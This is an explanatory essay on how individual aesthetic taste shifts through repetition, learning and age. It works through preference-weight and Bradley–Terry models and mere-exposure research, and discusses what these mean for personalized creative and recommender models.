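# How individual aesthetic taste changes, and what that means for personalized creative models

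## What changes when a person's taste changes

Aesthetic taste is the pattern in what a person enjoys in art, music, food and writing. It differs between people and changes over a person's life through repetition, learning, expertise and age. Psychologists have written about these changes since at least 1876, when Gustav Fechner discussed how repeated contact affects liking. The subject now also matters to engineers who build personalized creative models, which generate images, music or text to fit one person's recorded preferences. That person's taste may have changed since those preferences were recorded.

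Nora, a hypothetical listener, grew up on pop. A flatmate plays her a jazz record and she dislikes it. He keeps playing it most evenings, and after some weeks she looks forward to it, except during one stretch when she has heard it so often that she leaves the room. She then takes an evening course on jazz and learns to follow the solos. Ten years later, she usually picks jazz over pop. Nora would describe all of this as a change in her taste, though it includes several different events.

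### One record, a style, or a feature

Liking here means how much a person enjoys or favors one work at one time. Taste is the pattern behind many likings, or which features and styles the person tends to favor. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Lawendowski, in *Temporal Stability Of Music Preferences As An Indicator Of Their Underlying Conditionings*, defines music preferences as reactions that show how far a person likes "certain songs or types of music", a definition that covers both.

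Nora may have come to like that one jazz record and nothing else in the genre. She may have come to like jazz as a style, in which case she will probably enjoy jazz albums she has never heard. Or she may now give more weight to a feature that jazz has a lot of, such as harmonic complexity, in which case she should also warm to string quartets. Her reactions to unfamiliar works can show which of these changes happened, but her opinion of the original record can't, because she would like it in all three cases.

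### Taste as a set of weights

A little algebra makes the distinction exact. We can describe each work by a list of numbers, x, with one number for each feature, and the person by a list of the same length, w, with the weight she gives each feature. Her liking for the work is then the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of each feature's number times its weight.

liking = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

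*Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for paintings. The features range from average hue and brightness contrast to how abstract or concrete a picture is. Each person has their own weights, which stay the same across paintings and so can be used to predict how much that person will like a painting they have never seen. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for the output of generative models.

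We can describe Nora's taste with two features, harmonic complexity and steadiness of beat, each scored from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented. At the start, her weights are −1 for complexity and 2 for a steady beat. Ten years later, they are 2 for complexity and 1 for a steady beat.

| Work | Complexity | Steady beat | Liking at the start | Liking ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz record | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
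| Pop song | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| String quartet | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.7 |

The jazz record's first entry is (−1 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.2) = −0.5, and its later one is (2 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.2) = 2.0. The works themselves have not changed. The quartet's entry has also risen, although Nora may not have listened to a quartet in that time.

The model needs an extra term to represent a change in liking for a single work. Suppose a month of evenings listening to the record adds 0.8 to her liking for it without changing her weights. The record goes from −0.5 to 0.3, while another jazz record with identical features stays at −0.5. Statisticians use models like this. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a family in which every item has a score of its own plus a weighted sum of its features. The model can also represent a change confined to one style if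 that style is a feature. Wei and colleagues treat styles as features in a worked example about writing, where the five features of a text are how formal, casual, poetic, technical and humorous it is.

Liking can also change because a person perceives the same item differently. After her evening course, Nora may hear a tune with variations where she used to hear a blur of notes. The features x that she perceives would then have changed, while her weights w stayed the same. Most formal work keeps each item's features fixed, including *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022), which openly calls this restrictive. With x held fixed, a change in Nora's hearing has to show up as a change in w.

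The weighted sum is also too simple for a listener who likes moderate complexity best, because more of a positively weighted feature always raises the score. Describing that listener's taste requires an added feature, such as distance from the ideal level. One set of weights also may not fit everything a person looks at or eats. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* reports that basic visual features contribute differently to preferences for fractal images, faces and snack foods, so it seems safer to treat w as describing taste within one domain.

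### From an evening to a lifetime

The causes of change work at very different speeds. The quickest is satiation, a temporary fall in liking from too much recent repetition. It can set in within minutes for a food and over hours or days for a record. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, compares a person's current desire to a snapshot from a film that is still running. Liking usually recovers after a break of hours or days, but Redden warns that satiation on a favorite song sometimes lasts for weeks.

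Familiarity builds over weeks. The mere exposure effect is a change in liking, usually a rise, that comes from repeated contact with a thing without any reward. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude. "Mere" exposure meant only that the person was able to perceive the thing. On this account, Nora could come to like the record without any praise for it or reward for listening. Her case is harder than the standard one because definitions of the effect often specify a stimulus that is neutral at first, and she began by disliking the record.

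Repetition builds both familiarity, which raises liking, and satiation, which lowers it. Say that after twenty evenings familiarity has added 0.8 to Nora's liking for the record and satiation has taken away 1.0. Her liking is now −0.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.7, lower than the −0.5 of the day she first heard it. After two weeks away from the record, the satiation has gone but the familiarity remains, so her liking is 0.3. Anyone who asked her on the twentieth evening would have concluded that repetition had put her off the record.

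Learning, which takes months or years, can change processing fluency, the ease with which the mind perceives or understands something. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) distinguishes perceptual fluency, which concerns identifying the physical stimulus, from conceptual fluency, which concerns its meaning and its connection to what a person knows. For Nora, perceptual fluency is the ease of picking out the bass line, and conceptual fluency is the ease of recognizing that a solo reworks an old show tune. Repetition, a faster process, can also raise fluency, so it and learning may work partly through the same mechanism.

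A liking gained in this way is an acquired taste, which means that the person did not enjoy the thing at first and came to like it through experience, learning or effort. Arielli (2018), in *Acquired Taste*, gives jazz as an example and distinguishes a weak sense of the term from a strong one. In the weak sense, people discover a taste or learn enough to appreciate something. In the strong sense, they mold their own preferences, sometimes by forcing a liking that was not there. If Nora took the course out of curiosity and found that she could now hear what was going on, she acquired the taste in the weak sense. If she wanted to impress the flatmate and kept at it until she enjoyed it, she acquired it in the strong sense. Arielli notes that philosophers dispute how authentic a taste acquired in the strong sense is.

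Aging changes taste over decades. Bonneville Roussy et al. (2017) examine changes in musical preference by stage of adulthood, commonly set at ages 18–25, 26–39, 40–65 and beyond. Nora could move from one stage to the next in her ten years, but she also had the flatmate, the course and thousands of hours of listening in that time, so comparing only her own taste before and after would not show how much age contributed.

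Preference drift is a lasting change in a person's taste, whatever its cause. The move in Nora's weights from (−1, 2) to (2, 1) is an example. Her week of leaving the room is not drift, and neither is a new fondness for one record.

### How choices become scores

Nobody can observe w directly, so researchers and companies infer it from what people report or do. They mostly record preferences as ratings, rankings or choices. A rating is a number on a scale, such as the one Iigaya and colleagues use, which runs from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "very much". Ratings show how much a person likes a work, but they depend on how that person uses the scale, and Nora's 2 at age twenty may not mean the same as her 2 at thirty. A ranking puts several works in order but doesn't show how much more the person likes one than the next. A choice between two works is the simplest record.

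A choice carries little information, and people are not consistent: Nora may pick jazz on Tuesday and pop on Wednesday. The Bradley–Terry rule deals with this by turning the gap between two scores into a probability. If works A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs toward 100% as the gap grows. With Nora's likings as the scores, the gap between the jazz record and the pop song at the start is −0.5 − 1.6 = −2.1, so she picks jazz about 11% of the time. Ten years later the gap is 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7, and she picks it about 67% of the time.

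In practice, the scores are calculated from the choices. If Nora picks jazz 67 times in 100, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 67/33, or about 0.7. The rule can also predict choices she has never faced. If she picks album A over B three times in four, and B over C two times in three, it predicts that she will pick A over C six times in seven. The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to rankings by assuming that the person picks a favorite from the whole set, then a favorite from what is left, and so on.

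When the works have known features, we can work out the weights from the same choices, because the gap between two works is w · (x(A) − x(B)). How much we can learn about the weights depends on which pairs we use. The jazz record scores 0.7 higher than the pop song on complexity and 0.7 lower on steadiness of beat, so choices between them reveal only the difference between Nora's two weights. Weights of (2, 1) and (0, −1) predict the same choices between these two works. We would have to offer her other pairs to find out whether she has come to enjoy complexity or has merely tired of a steady beat.

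Fang and colleagues explain that the rule uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. Nora's choices therefore cannot show whether she likes jazz more than she used to or likes pop less. They would not even show that she had lost interest in music altogether, if all her scores fell by the same amount.

Consistency raises a similar problem. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) multiplies the gap by a factor, β. With a gap of 0.7, a β of 5 raises Nora's 67% to 97%, and a β of 0.2 lowers it to about 53%. Doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every weight, so a person who has only begun to choose more carefully can look like one whose taste has grown stronger.

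The rule also assumes that a person's preferences form one consistent order. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as an example where this fails. Nora could prefer song A to B for its rhythm, B to C for its melody, and C to A for its singer, and no set of scores could reproduce all three preferences.

### Why a fixed w matters to a personalized model

A personalized creative model usually contains or relies on a reward model, a model trained to predict how much people, or one person, will like an output. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry rule to fit one weight vector per user from records of which of two images the user preferred, then steers an image generator toward pictures with a high predicted score. Other systems store a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one person's taste, whose individual entries need not correspond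 to a readable trait such as complexity. In either case, old choices are useful only to the extent that w has stayed the same. Suppose a system holds Nora's choices between the jazz record and the pop song, half from the start and half from ten years later, and treats them all as evidence of one fixed taste. Jazz wins 11% of the early choices and 67% of the late ones, or about 39% overall, so the system will keep making pop for Nora even though she now prefers jazz.

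Curmei and colleagues observe that much research on recommender systems still treats preferences as static, explicitly or not, which amounts to assuming a fixed w. That assumption is often reasonable over a single session but doubtful over years. Curmei and colleagues instead let w change at each step by an amount that can depend on everything the person has seen so far. A static taste is the special case in which that amount is always zero.

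Some of what a person has seen may come from the system itself. Induced change is the part of preference drift that the system causes while it is learning the person's taste. Nora's evening course therefore doesn't count as a source of induced change, but listening to many generated songs might. If the songs alter her preferences and the system then learns from the altered preferences, the result is a feedback loop. Induced change is entrenchment when it fixes or narrows a taste the person already has, as when steady pop makes the young Nora want a steady beat even more. It is reshaping when it moves her taste in a new direction, for instance if the system adds richer harmonies to her pop songs until her weight on complexity turns from negative to positive.

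## How repetition changes liking for a single work

Repetition usually raises liking for something new, but the rise is modest and can stop or reverse. How much liking rises depends on the material, how closely people attend to it, and how many times they have already encountered it.

### Zajonc's words, characters and faces

Zajonc's 1968 experiments used things that nobody had a taste for yet. In the first, 72 people looked at cards with seven-letter nonsense words, believing the study was about how people pronounce foreign words. They saw each card for about two seconds while the experimenter read the word aloud, and they repeated it. Each word appeared 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, in random order, over 86 trials. Zajonc then told the participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. They also rated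 two words they had never seen.

Nobody rated the words before the training, so the effect is a difference in ratings between words that people had seen more and less often. That difference could also reflect which words came up most. In an earlier experiment by Johnson, Thomson and Frincke, the same word came up ten times for everyone, and people may have liked the sound of it. Zajonc rotated the words so that each appeared at every frequency for some participants. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them 5, 10 or 25 times than from people who had seen them twice, once or never.

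Practice makes a word easier to pronounce, which might have explained the result. Zajonc therefore ran a second experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. In a third, he showed participants yearbook photographs of male students and asked how much they might like each man.

| Material | Question | Mean rating, never seen | Mean rating after 25 exposures | Items with higher ratings at high exposure |
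|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | How good is the meaning? | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | How good is the meaning? | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Faces | How much might you like this man? | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

The gains run from about 0.8 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, enough to move the average item from slightly below the neutral point of 3 to slightly above it. Participants rated liking only in the third experiment, though Zajonc expected that liking ratings would have shown the same pattern in the other two.

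Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 1 exposure to 2 raises ratings as much as going from 10 to 20. After 1,000 exposures, ten more add only about a seventieth of what a doubling would. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect from repeating ordinary English words. A logarithmic curve never falls, but Zajonc left open whether liking starts to fall after some number of repetitions.

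### The average effect and its shape

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis covered the two decades of research that followed and found an overall correlation of r = 0.26 between exposure and liking. In a comparison of two equal-sized groups of ratings, one for familiar items and one for unfamiliar items, that correlation would mean the averages differ by about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen rating from the familiar group would then be higher than one from the unfamiliar group about 65% of the time. Repetition increases liking on average, but the number of times a person has met a work predicts poorly whether that person likes it.

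The effect also varies a good deal around the average. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) report in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* that Bornstein found a stronger effect when items were complex, when repeated items were mixed in with others, when exposures were brief, when there were relatively few repetitions, and when there was a delay between the last exposure and the rating. Increases in liking often leveled off after about ten exposures.

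*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 268 curves from 81 articles to determine how liking changes with repeated exposure. According to *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022), the analysis fitted each set of average ratings with an equation containing the number of exposures and its square. The first term was positive and the second negative, so liking followed an inverted U, rising to a peak and then declining. The pattern held for visual material but not for sounds. It appeared with exposures shorter than 10 seconds or longer than a minute, and in studies that collected ratings after all the exposures.

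### Working through the curve

An equation with invented numbers shows what such a curve implies. Let L₀ be a person's liking for a work before any repetition and n the number of exposures since then:

L(n) = L₀ + 0.06n − 0.0015n²

| Exposures (n) | Change in liking from the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.17 |
| 10 | +0.45 |
| 20 | +0.60 |
| 30 | +0.45 |
| 40 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.75 |

The slope of the curve after n exposures is 0.06 − 0.003n, so liking peaks at 20 exposures, 0.6 points above where it began. Half of that gain comes within the first six exposures. After the peak, each exposure lowers liking slightly, and by 40 exposures it is back to its starting level.

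Researchers who sampled this curve at different points would disagree about what repetition does. Comparing 0 with 10 exposures shows a rise, comparing 20 with 40 shows a fall, and comparing 0 with 40 shows no effect. Ratings are ambiguous for the same reason. If Nora rates a song 0.45 points above her starting level, she may have heard it 10 times or 30 times. Ten more plays would take her to the peak in the first case and return her to her starting level in the second. A system that stores her rating without the number of plays cannot predict which will happen.

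Another problem with the equation is that a quadratic with a negative squared term has to turn down somewhere, whether or not liking does. If true liking follows ln(1 + n), which rises forever, and a researcher samples it at Zajonc's six exposure counts, the best-fitting quadratic is 0.305 + 0.302n − 0.0074n², which peaks at about 20 exposures. The signs of the two terms that Montoya and colleagues found are therefore compatible with liking that only levels off. To show that liking really falls, researchers need data in which ratings are lower at high exposure counts than at middle ones.

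The equation also omits time, so n is the same for twenty plays in one afternoon as for twenty plays over a year, although the plays in one afternoon would cause far more satiation.

### Music in the laboratory

Szpunar and colleagues found a real fall in liking. In their second experiment, 40 students heard 15-second excerpts of classical music, from Bach to Tchaikovsky. Each student heard two excerpts twice, two 8 times and two 32 times, then rated these and six new excerpts from 1 to 7. Half of the students had to name the lead instrument each time, which made them listen closely. The other half heard the music quietly in the left ear while they followed a Stephen King story in the right ear and pressed a button whenever the narrator said "the" or "and".

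Among the close listeners, liking rose up to 8 hearings and then fell. After 32 hearings, it was no higher than for excerpts they had never heard. Their average liking ranged from 3.50 to 4.65, so it rose and fell by about a point in a session of roughly 40 minutes. Among the distracted listeners, liking rose with each increase in the number of hearings, up to 32.

The experiment does not isolate attention as the cause of the difference, because the distracted students also heard the music more softly and in only one ear. It also does not show how long the fall in liking lasts. The students rated the music right after the exposures, when satiation would be strongest, and some of their liking might have returned by the next day.

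The other two experiments used less musical material. In one, students heard bare sequences of piano tones 4, 16 or 64 times. Close listeners, who had to count the tones, liked the sequences equally well however often they heard them, while distracted listeners liked them slightly more with repetition. The other experiment used short sequences on six different instruments. Close listeners' liking followed a small inverted U that peaked at 4 hearings, while distracted listeners' liking again rose steadily. The number of repetitions alone therefore can't explain the fall in liking, since 64 hearings of dull tones did not lower it and 32 hearings of real music erased a large gain. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that liking may have to rise substantially before it can fall substantially.

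The spacing of hearings may matter as much as the material. Zajonc describes a 1924 classroom study in which Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to students once a week for 25 weeks. Liking for the classical records rose and liking for the jazz stayed the same, whereas Szpunar and colleagues saw liking drop sharply after 32 hearings in one session. This comparison is only suggestive. Zajonc warns that in most of these early studies the teacher ran the experiment in class, often after expressing a preference, and that students could influence each other by answering aloud.

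### Music in streaming logs

Sguerra and colleagues, who work at the streaming service Deezer, looked for the same curve in ordinary listening. They took 124 tracks from seven albums released on the same day in November 2021 and followed listeners for two months. They counted each time a track came on as an exposure, and each play of 30 seconds or more as a sign of interest. The data cover 125,000 users who reached 40 exposures to at least one track.

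The share of plays that lasted 30 seconds rose over the first few exposures, peaked and then slowly declined. The fitted curve peaks at 12 exposures. Sguerra and colleagues also tracked 30 classic rock albums at least 25 years old, whose songs many users would have known already. For these, the share only declined, as expected if the early rise comes from getting to know a song.

The early rise is very small. The fitted equation is

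y = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

where x is the exposure number and the normal distribution converts y into a probability. It gives a probability of about 78.9% at the second exposure, 79.5% at the twelfth and roughly 75% at the fortieth. The coefficients are rounded, and Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetrical curve does not fit the data well, so these percentages are approximate. Still, they put the gain from becoming familiar with a song at less than one percentage point and the later loss at several.

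Everyone in the data reached 40 exposures, so the decline can't come from a change in who was listening. But as Sguerra and colleagues point out, people who play a new track 40 times in two months are mostly fans. The data leave out listeners who tired of a song after five plays and never returned to it, so the peak at 12 exposures describes enthusiasts. A skip is also an imperfect sign of dislike, since people skip songs they love when they aren't in the mood for them.

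In the laboratory, Zajonc decided how often each participant saw each word, whereas Deezer's users chose much of what they played. Someone may return to a song because a friend praised it or a concert is coming up, and their interest and exposure would then rise together. The logs show how interest changes as plays accumulate, but they do not prove that the plays alone cause the change.

Sguerra and colleagues note that the meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues fitted a U-shaped curve for sounds, the reverse of what they found. In support of their own result, they cite a 2017 review by Chmiel and Schubert, in which 50 of 57 studies of music preference were compatible with an inverted U. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review also accepted studies that fit only one segment of the curve, so a study in which liking only rose or only fell could count as compatible.

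The experiments of Szpunar and colleagues suggest why one average curve for all sounds may not mean much. Their six groups of listeners produced two inverted Us, three steady rises and one flat line, depending on what they heard and how they listened. None of the six was U-shaped, so the meta-analytic result for sound remains unexplained. For real music that people listen to attentively, the close listeners in these experiments and the Deezer logs seem a better guide than an average that may mix symphonies with bare tones. Both show liking rise and then fall, but the peak comes after a different number of hearings in each. Szpunar and colleagues tested only 2, 8 and 32 hearings, so the peak in their experiment could be well above or below 8. Their listeners also heard all the repetitions in one session, while Deezer's users spread theirs over weeks.

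### Paintings and the question of quality

Researchers have disputed whether repetition increases liking for a painting regardless of how good it is. In 2003, the psychologist James Cutting argued that mere exposure does much to form and maintain the artistic canon, the set of works that a culture treats as its best. *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, a Duke University doctoral dissertation (Smith, 2025), summarizes part of the evidence. Cutting counted how often French Impressionist paintings appeared in books in a university library, and adults tended to prefer those that appeared more often. This correlation held regardless of how often people recognized the paintings, but it did not appear in children's preferences.

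This correlation does not show that exposure causes liking. Editors may reproduce a painting because it is good, and adults may like it for the same reason. Zajonc noted the same problem with flowers, since people may like roses because they see so many of them, or growers may plant so many because people like them. The result for children supports the exposure explanation, because children have had less time to come across the paintings, but it could equally mean that children are worse at seeing what makes a painting good.

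Cutting also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. In class, he briefly showed undergraduates both famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. Meskin, Moore and colleagues report in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* that these students later chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen them in class. Cutting set the frequencies himself, so editors' judgment cannot account for the difference.

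Those paintings were all Impressionist works, however, and the experiment did not test how repetition affects liking for bad paintings. In a study published in 2013, Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work critics have dismissed as kitsch. People liked the Kinkade paintings less after repeated exposure, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not decline. Meskin and colleagues concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. They proposed repeated viewing as a rough test for bad art, since it will make people like bad art less and should make them like other art more.

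The decline in liking for Kinkade's paintings is evidence against the claim that repetition always raises liking. It doesn't refute Cutting's experiment, because exposure could raise liking for competent paintings and lower it for poor ones. But it is much weaker evidence that liking fell because Kinkade's paintings are bad, since the study compared only two artists. Millais and Kinkade also differ in period, subject, technique and perhaps how much their pictures resemble one another, and any of these differences could make viewers tire of one artist sooner. Adding more viewers or more paintings by the same two artists would not solve this problem.

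Comparing two artists can establish little about whether quality affects how repetition changes liking. Suppose quality has no influence, and repetition changes liking for each artist's work differently for other reasons. There is still a 1 in 2 chance that the artist critics call bad will come out lower. With two good and two bad artists, the chance that both bad ones come out below both good ones is 1 in 6. With three of each it is 1 in 20, and with four of each it is 1 in 70. An experiment would therefore need at least three artists on each side for even a perfect separation to reach the usual 5% standard of evidence.

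The argument has other gaps. Smith describes the result as a decline for paintings that people liked less to begin with, but low initial liking is not the same as low quality. The Millais result also supports only half of the proposed test, because the test requires liking for those paintings to rise, and Meskin and colleagues report only that it did not fall.

The way they chose bad art is also a problem. Smith notes that three of the authors chose Kinkade using their own artistic judgment. While preparing follow-up experiments, the group considered the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but they came to like his pictures more as they kept looking at them. They dropped him, reasoning that they should have come to like bad paintings less. If researchers exclude every supposedly bad painting that people come to like more, they can't discover that repeated viewing sometimes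 increases liking for bad paintings. A fairer test would collect judgments of quality from other people before any repetition began and compare several good and bad artists whose work viewers liked equally at first sight.

### When repetition leaves liking unchanged

Smith's experiments suggest that a few repetitions may not change how much people like some art. In the first experiment, 87 people saw 32 of 64 abstract paintings three times each, for three seconds at a time, and then rated all 64 on a scale from 1 to 5. Repeated and new paintings both averaged about 2.85.

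Smith then took the 20 paintings whose ratings had benefited most from repetition and tested them on new participants. If the earlier gains had been real, an effect should have been easier to find with these paintings. Among the 82 people who rated liking, repeated paintings averaged 2.97 and new ones 2.98, so the gains in the first experiment were probably chance differences between paintings. Two more experiments used surrealist landscapes that Smith had made with an AI image generator, again with three repetitions. Average liking was 3.17 for repeated images and 3.13 for new ones among 88 participants in one experiment, and 3.13 and 3.11 among 303 participants in the other.

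Just three exposures would add 0.17 points on the invented curve above, and Smith's largest experiment found a difference of 0.02. This rules out a steep early rise for these images under these conditions, but doesn't show what 10 or 20 viewings would do. It is also unclear whether the difference was small because the images were art. Smith reads the earlier meta-analyses as evidence that artworks resist the mere exposure effect. To check the method, she ran a similar procedure with Chinese characters, which had produced the effect in older studies. After five exposures, 36 students gave repeated characters an average of 3.44 and new ones 3.38, a difference too uncertain to show whether the procedure can produce the effect. A short procedure on a screen may produce weak effects with any material.

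In the experiment with the 20 selected paintings, three brief viewings made the paintings less moving, though not less liked. Another 84 people rated how much each painting moved them. Smith told them to judge how beautiful, compelling or powerful they found it, and explained that a strange or even ugly painting could be moving. New paintings averaged 3.19 and repeated ones 2.96. Because separate groups rated liking and being moved, Smith also compared the advantage of new paintings between the groups. It was an estimated 0.20 standard deviations larger for being moved (95% interval 0.06 to 0.35). A record of likes alone would therefore not show that repetition had made the paintings less moving.

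## Why repetition changes liking, and whether the change spreads to a style

Psychologists have several explanations for why repetition changes liking. They differ on whether a person comes to like only the repeated work or also the features it shares with other works. This matters for personalized creative models because a generator rarely shows the same work twice, so it can change a person's taste through exposure only if liking spreads from the works she has encountered to new ones that resemble them.

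### Wariness of new things

Zajonc argues that people are tense and alert when they first meet a new thing because it might be dangerous. If nothing bad happens, the tension fades over the next few encounters and they feel better about the thing. In a later article, *Mere Exposure: A Gateway to the Subliminal*, Zajonc treats this as a kind of conditioning in which the absence of anything unpleasant takes the place of a reward.

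On this account, repetition should improve a person's general mood as well as their opinion of the repeated thing. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc tested this with 74 students in *Subliminal Mere Exposure* (2000). They flashed Chinese characters on a screen for five thousandths of a second each, too briefly for anyone to identify them. One group saw five characters five times each, and the other saw 25 characters once each. The students who saw repeated characters chose happier faces to represent their mood (an average of 2.75 against 2.26 on a five-point scale) and rated themselves happier (3.67 against 3.21). The difference on a third scale, from depressed to upbeat, was smaller and could have been due to chance.

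Fading tension also explains why each repetition increases liking less than the one before. But seeing a harmless painting again should not make it less likeable, so fading tension does not explain why liking falls after many repetitions, as it did for people who listened closely in Szpunar and colleagues' study and for viewers of Kinkade's paintings.

### Ease mistaken for liking

Another explanation is processing fluency. Repetition makes the jazz record easier for Nora to take in. When someone asks whether she likes it, she notices the ease, doesn't know where it comes from, and takes it as a sign that she likes the music. The same mistake should affect other judgments, and Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues note in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation* that repetition can also make things seem brighter or truer.

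If Nora remembers hearing the record nine times, she can attribute the ease to repetition and should be less likely to mistake it for liking. The effect should therefore be weaker among people who remember the repetitions. In Bornstein's meta-analysis, the effect was indeed smaller when people recognized the items well. Van Dessel and colleagues found the opposite in three online experiments, in which 3,623 participants saw invented words or brand names up to 12 times. The effect was more robust among people who accurately remembered how often each item had appeared. However, the researchers did not manipulate memory, so people who paid more attention may have remembered more and, for some other reason, also liked the items more.

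Van Dessel and colleagues also tested people's reactions without asking for their opinions. One test compares how quickly people sort a word when it shares a response key with pleasant words and when it shares one with unpleasant words. Two of the three tests showed an effect of repetition, contrary to versions of the fluency explanation in which repetition changes only the ratings people give when asked. In earlier work by the same group, telling people how often a word would appear changed their reactions to it, although the word never appeared. Fluency can't explain that, because nobody had processed the word. People may instead infer that common things are safe or good, though Van Dessel and colleagues caution that instructions and real exposure may work differently.

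A simpler version of the explanation is that ease is pleasant in itself, so repetition can increase liking without people making any mistake. This version is consistent with the results on memory and on indirect tests, but not with the experiment with instructions. Neither version explains why liking can fall with more repetition, because a twentieth hearing should be at least as easy as a tenth.

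### Learning and tedium

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that repetition raises liking by helping people learn a work and lowers liking by making the work tedious. He connected both effects to arousal potential, which is how strongly a thing stimulates a person through qualities such as novelty and complexity. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (2024) quotes a 1970 passage in which Berlyne wrote that pleasure is highest at moderate arousal potential and eventually turns into displeasure as arousal potential increases. The jazz record is too stimulating for Nora on the first evening. As it becomes familiar, its arousal potential falls to a moderate level, where she enjoys it most. Further repetition leaves it with too little to hold her attention.

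Berlyne's explanation accounts for the rise and fall in liking among Szpunar and colleagues' close listeners. It also explains why distracted listeners showed no fall, since they would have learned the music more slowly. It fits less well with the results for bare piano tones. Such simple material should become tedious soonest, but close listeners never came to like it less. In *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, two large samples of people chose between melodies and tended to prefer those of medium predictability, which separately supports a moderate optimum. But that experiment compared different melodies, and Berlyne's explanation also requires a person's liking for a single melody to change in the same way as repetition makes it more predictable.

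A more specific prediction is that once Nora has tired of the record, a slightly different version should please her more than the original because it is a little more novel.

### Standing out from the rest

Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that how often people encounter an item matters mainly relative to how often they encounter other items. An item that appears more often than the items around it stands out, and people like things that stand out. Their theory also predicts that people will have more extreme opinions and more intense emotions about such items.

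Mrkva and Van Boven first compared older experiments in which people had seen a Chinese character nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when others in the same slideshow had appeared three times, 0.20 when others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others had appeared 243 times. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran one that varied relative and absolute exposure separately. Items seen nine times were better liked when the other items had appeared less often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

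This explains why repetition had no significant effect on liking in the experiments in Bornstein's meta-analysis that presented only one item at a time. An item on its own has nothing to stand out from. Neither wariness nor fluency explains that result. The theory also offers a reason for the Kinkade result. Standing out makes people like a thing more, but it also makes their opinion more extreme. For a painting they already dislike, the first effect raises liking and the second lowers it.

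The theory has trouble explaining results for well-liked music. The excerpts that Szpunar and colleagues played most often had the highest relative exposure, so they should have been the close listeners' favorites, but they were not. The theory also predicts stronger emotion, but three viewings made Smith's paintings less moving. This counts against the theory only moderately, because being moved by a painting is not quite the same as feeling intense emotion about it.

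### Keeping something in mind

People may also come to like repeated items more because they rehearse them mentally. Kirby (2014) tested this in six experiments for a University of Washington thesis, *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*. In a typical experiment, students had to remember four letters and press the spacebar whenever one of them appeared. Four other letters appeared just as often but required no response. If only the number of exposures mattered, students would like both sets equally.

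Students preferred the letters they had kept in mind. In the preliminary experiment, half of the 85 students took a speeded sorting test of liking, which showed a preference of 1.08 standard deviations for the rehearsed letters. Pressing a key might have caused this preference. In the next experiment, with 367 students, some therefore pressed the key only for letters they were not rehearsing. The preference for rehearsed letters was about the same. It was 0.84 standard deviations on the sorting test and 0.34 when students chose the more attractive letter. With abstract images instead of letters, the preference was 0.91 standard deviations even for direct choices. Participants preferred the rehearsed items in all six experiments.

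These effects are large, but the task made the two sets being compared unequal. Students may have come to like the letters they were looking for, or to dislike the ones that got in the way. Rehearsal would explain why people with accurate memories showed a more robust effect in Van Dessel and colleagues' experiments, but not why liking kept rising among Szpunar and colleagues' distracted listeners, who could hardly have been rehearsing the music.

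### Brielmann and Dayan's model

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, combine ease and learning in one equation. They start from the idea that the mind is always trying to perceive and predict the world well, and that aesthetic value reflects how well this is going. Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in a talk with the same title, describe two sources of value. One is immediate sensory reward, which is higher when a work fits what the person has learned to expect. The other is the reward of learning, which is higher when the work prepares the person for what they will meet in the future. The value of a work at time t is

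A(t) = w₀ + w_r · r(t) + w_V · ΔV(t)

where r is the sensory reward, ΔV is the change in expected future reward that the encounter produces, w_r and w_V are the weights on the two, and w₀ is a constant.

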